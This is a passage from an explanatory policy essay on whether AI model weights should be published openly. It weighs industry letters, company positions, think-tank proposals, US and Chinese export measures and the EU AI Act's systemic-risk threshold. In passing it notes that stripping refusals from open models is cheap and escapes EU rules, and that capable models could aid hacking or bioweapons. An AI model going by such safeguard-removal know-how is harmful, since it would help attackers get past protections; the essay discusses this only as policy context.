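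The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Seger and colleagues would object that harm has to occur before anyone can demonstrate it, and that the weights would already be public by then.

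Many signatories would gain financially. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and it has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, another signatory. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models want cheaper ones. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, welcoming the "price pressure" from Chinese models. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence for the signatories' arguments, though these interests do not make the arguments wrong.

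Anthropic did not sign. In the company's reply, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He proposed instead that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass tests for dangerous skills before release. He also doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where a model might help somebody weaponise a virus quickly but a defence would take years.

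Mandatory testing would probably affect open developers more than closed ones. After a bad result, a closed developer can add filters and monitoring around the model, while an open developer might have to retrain or withhold it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers would benefit from closer scrutiny of their open rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep competitors out.

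Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, makes that accusation directly. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he argues that much AI safety work now aims to frighten people into restricting competitors. His main evidence is Hugging Face's experience with closed models and GLM-5.2 after the July breach. Ng also runs a fund that creates AI start-ups, which benefit from cheap models.

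That case supports Ng's claim that overly strict safeguards can harm defenders. It is weaker evidence about the safety of selling access to closed models, because the attack came from OpenAI's own test, not a customer. Ng compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend on who uses it, and would emphasize responsible use more. But open release makes irresponsible use harder to see and stop.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is more worried about the near future. In *The Defender's Window*, he explained that OpenAI had limited its models' hacking skills to trusted defenders, but other companies then published models a few months behind. He expected one due at the end of August 2026, almost certainly GLM-5.3, to make attacks much easier. He urged companies to find and fix their weaknesses immediately, but did not propose banning the model. He thought AI might eventually favour defenders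 by writing safer code. He recommended several OpenAI products for this work, though he acknowledged that competitors sell alternatives. Open models with similar skills would also give customers less reason to pay for OpenAI's restricted ones.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a middle course in *Beyond the Binary*, making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Developers could publish less dangerous models freely, but would have to withhold or restrict more dangerous ones until they had credible evidence that they could manage the risks. The proposal appeared in July 2025 and again in February 2026. Its authors sell no models, though their organisation exists to influence policy.

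*Beyond the binary*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, calls for public AI safety institutes to define risk thresholds and tests. It gives an example of the current inconsistency. Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a possible risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek published an updated version of its open model R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, which weakens the example, but no common standard required DeepSeek to measure it.

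Tiers work only if the developers of the strongest open models take part, and most of those developers are in China. This is one reason some people think restrictions cannot work at all. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from criminals an "unwinnable battle" and would put defence first. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that limits on American developers would not stop attackers elsewhere from getting comparable models. Stoica co-founded Databricks, which signed the July letter, and Uren's newsletter carries sponsored interviews with security companies.

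The argument is strong against restrictions by one country but weaker against delaying a release, and it does not apply equally to everything on a hub. For example, making deepfake models hard for schoolchildren to find would prevent some harm, even though nobody can eliminate the models.

### What governments have decided

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, conducted the first thorough US review, which President Biden had requested in a 2023 executive order. In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the NTIA weighed the marginal risks and benefits of open release and found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but declined to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act.

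President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Open release remained legal, and federal policy became more favourable to it. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for testing the most advanced models before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause under which the testing provisions do not authorise compulsory licences for publishing or distributing models.

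In August the administration left open-weight models out of the system. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the details. That same week, officials told AI companies that they might add open models later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). The exemption is odd from a safety standpoint, because testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, which the company can correct afterward.

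In a separate dispute over Chinese models, US officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies working with the developers. They backed off after objections from Silicon Valley, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Decoder. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any of these developers over their open models. It was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on what public bodies can buy, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

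The United States has acted more forcefully against closed models than open ones. The Next Web reported that the first American export controls on specific AI models, in June 2026, covered two from Anthropic, which then switched both off worldwide. Such an order works because the developer of a closed model still controls it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still help with open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building in protections for speech either way.

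The European Union's AI Act allows open release and exempts open developers from some requirements. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights and basic technical information under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the full documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that requires very large companies to get separate permission, as Llama's does, does not qualify for this exemption.

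The relief does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six. For Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, that gives 7.2 × 10²³, about 7% of the threshold. For the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, it gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, whether the weights are open or closed. Özcan and colleagues explain that because developers cannot monitor open weights after release, the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages them to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

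These duties fall on the developer, not the hub. People who modify a model normally take them on only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the Act's rules for general-purpose models do little about copies with their safeguards removed.

China may go further in controlling publication itself. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy certain models abroad, although foreigners could still use them through a website or programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get a simpler licence. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's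 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The effect on hubs would depend on how readily Chinese officials granted those licences. If they held back the strongest new versions of Qwen, attackers, defenders and safety researchers would all have to wait longer for better models.
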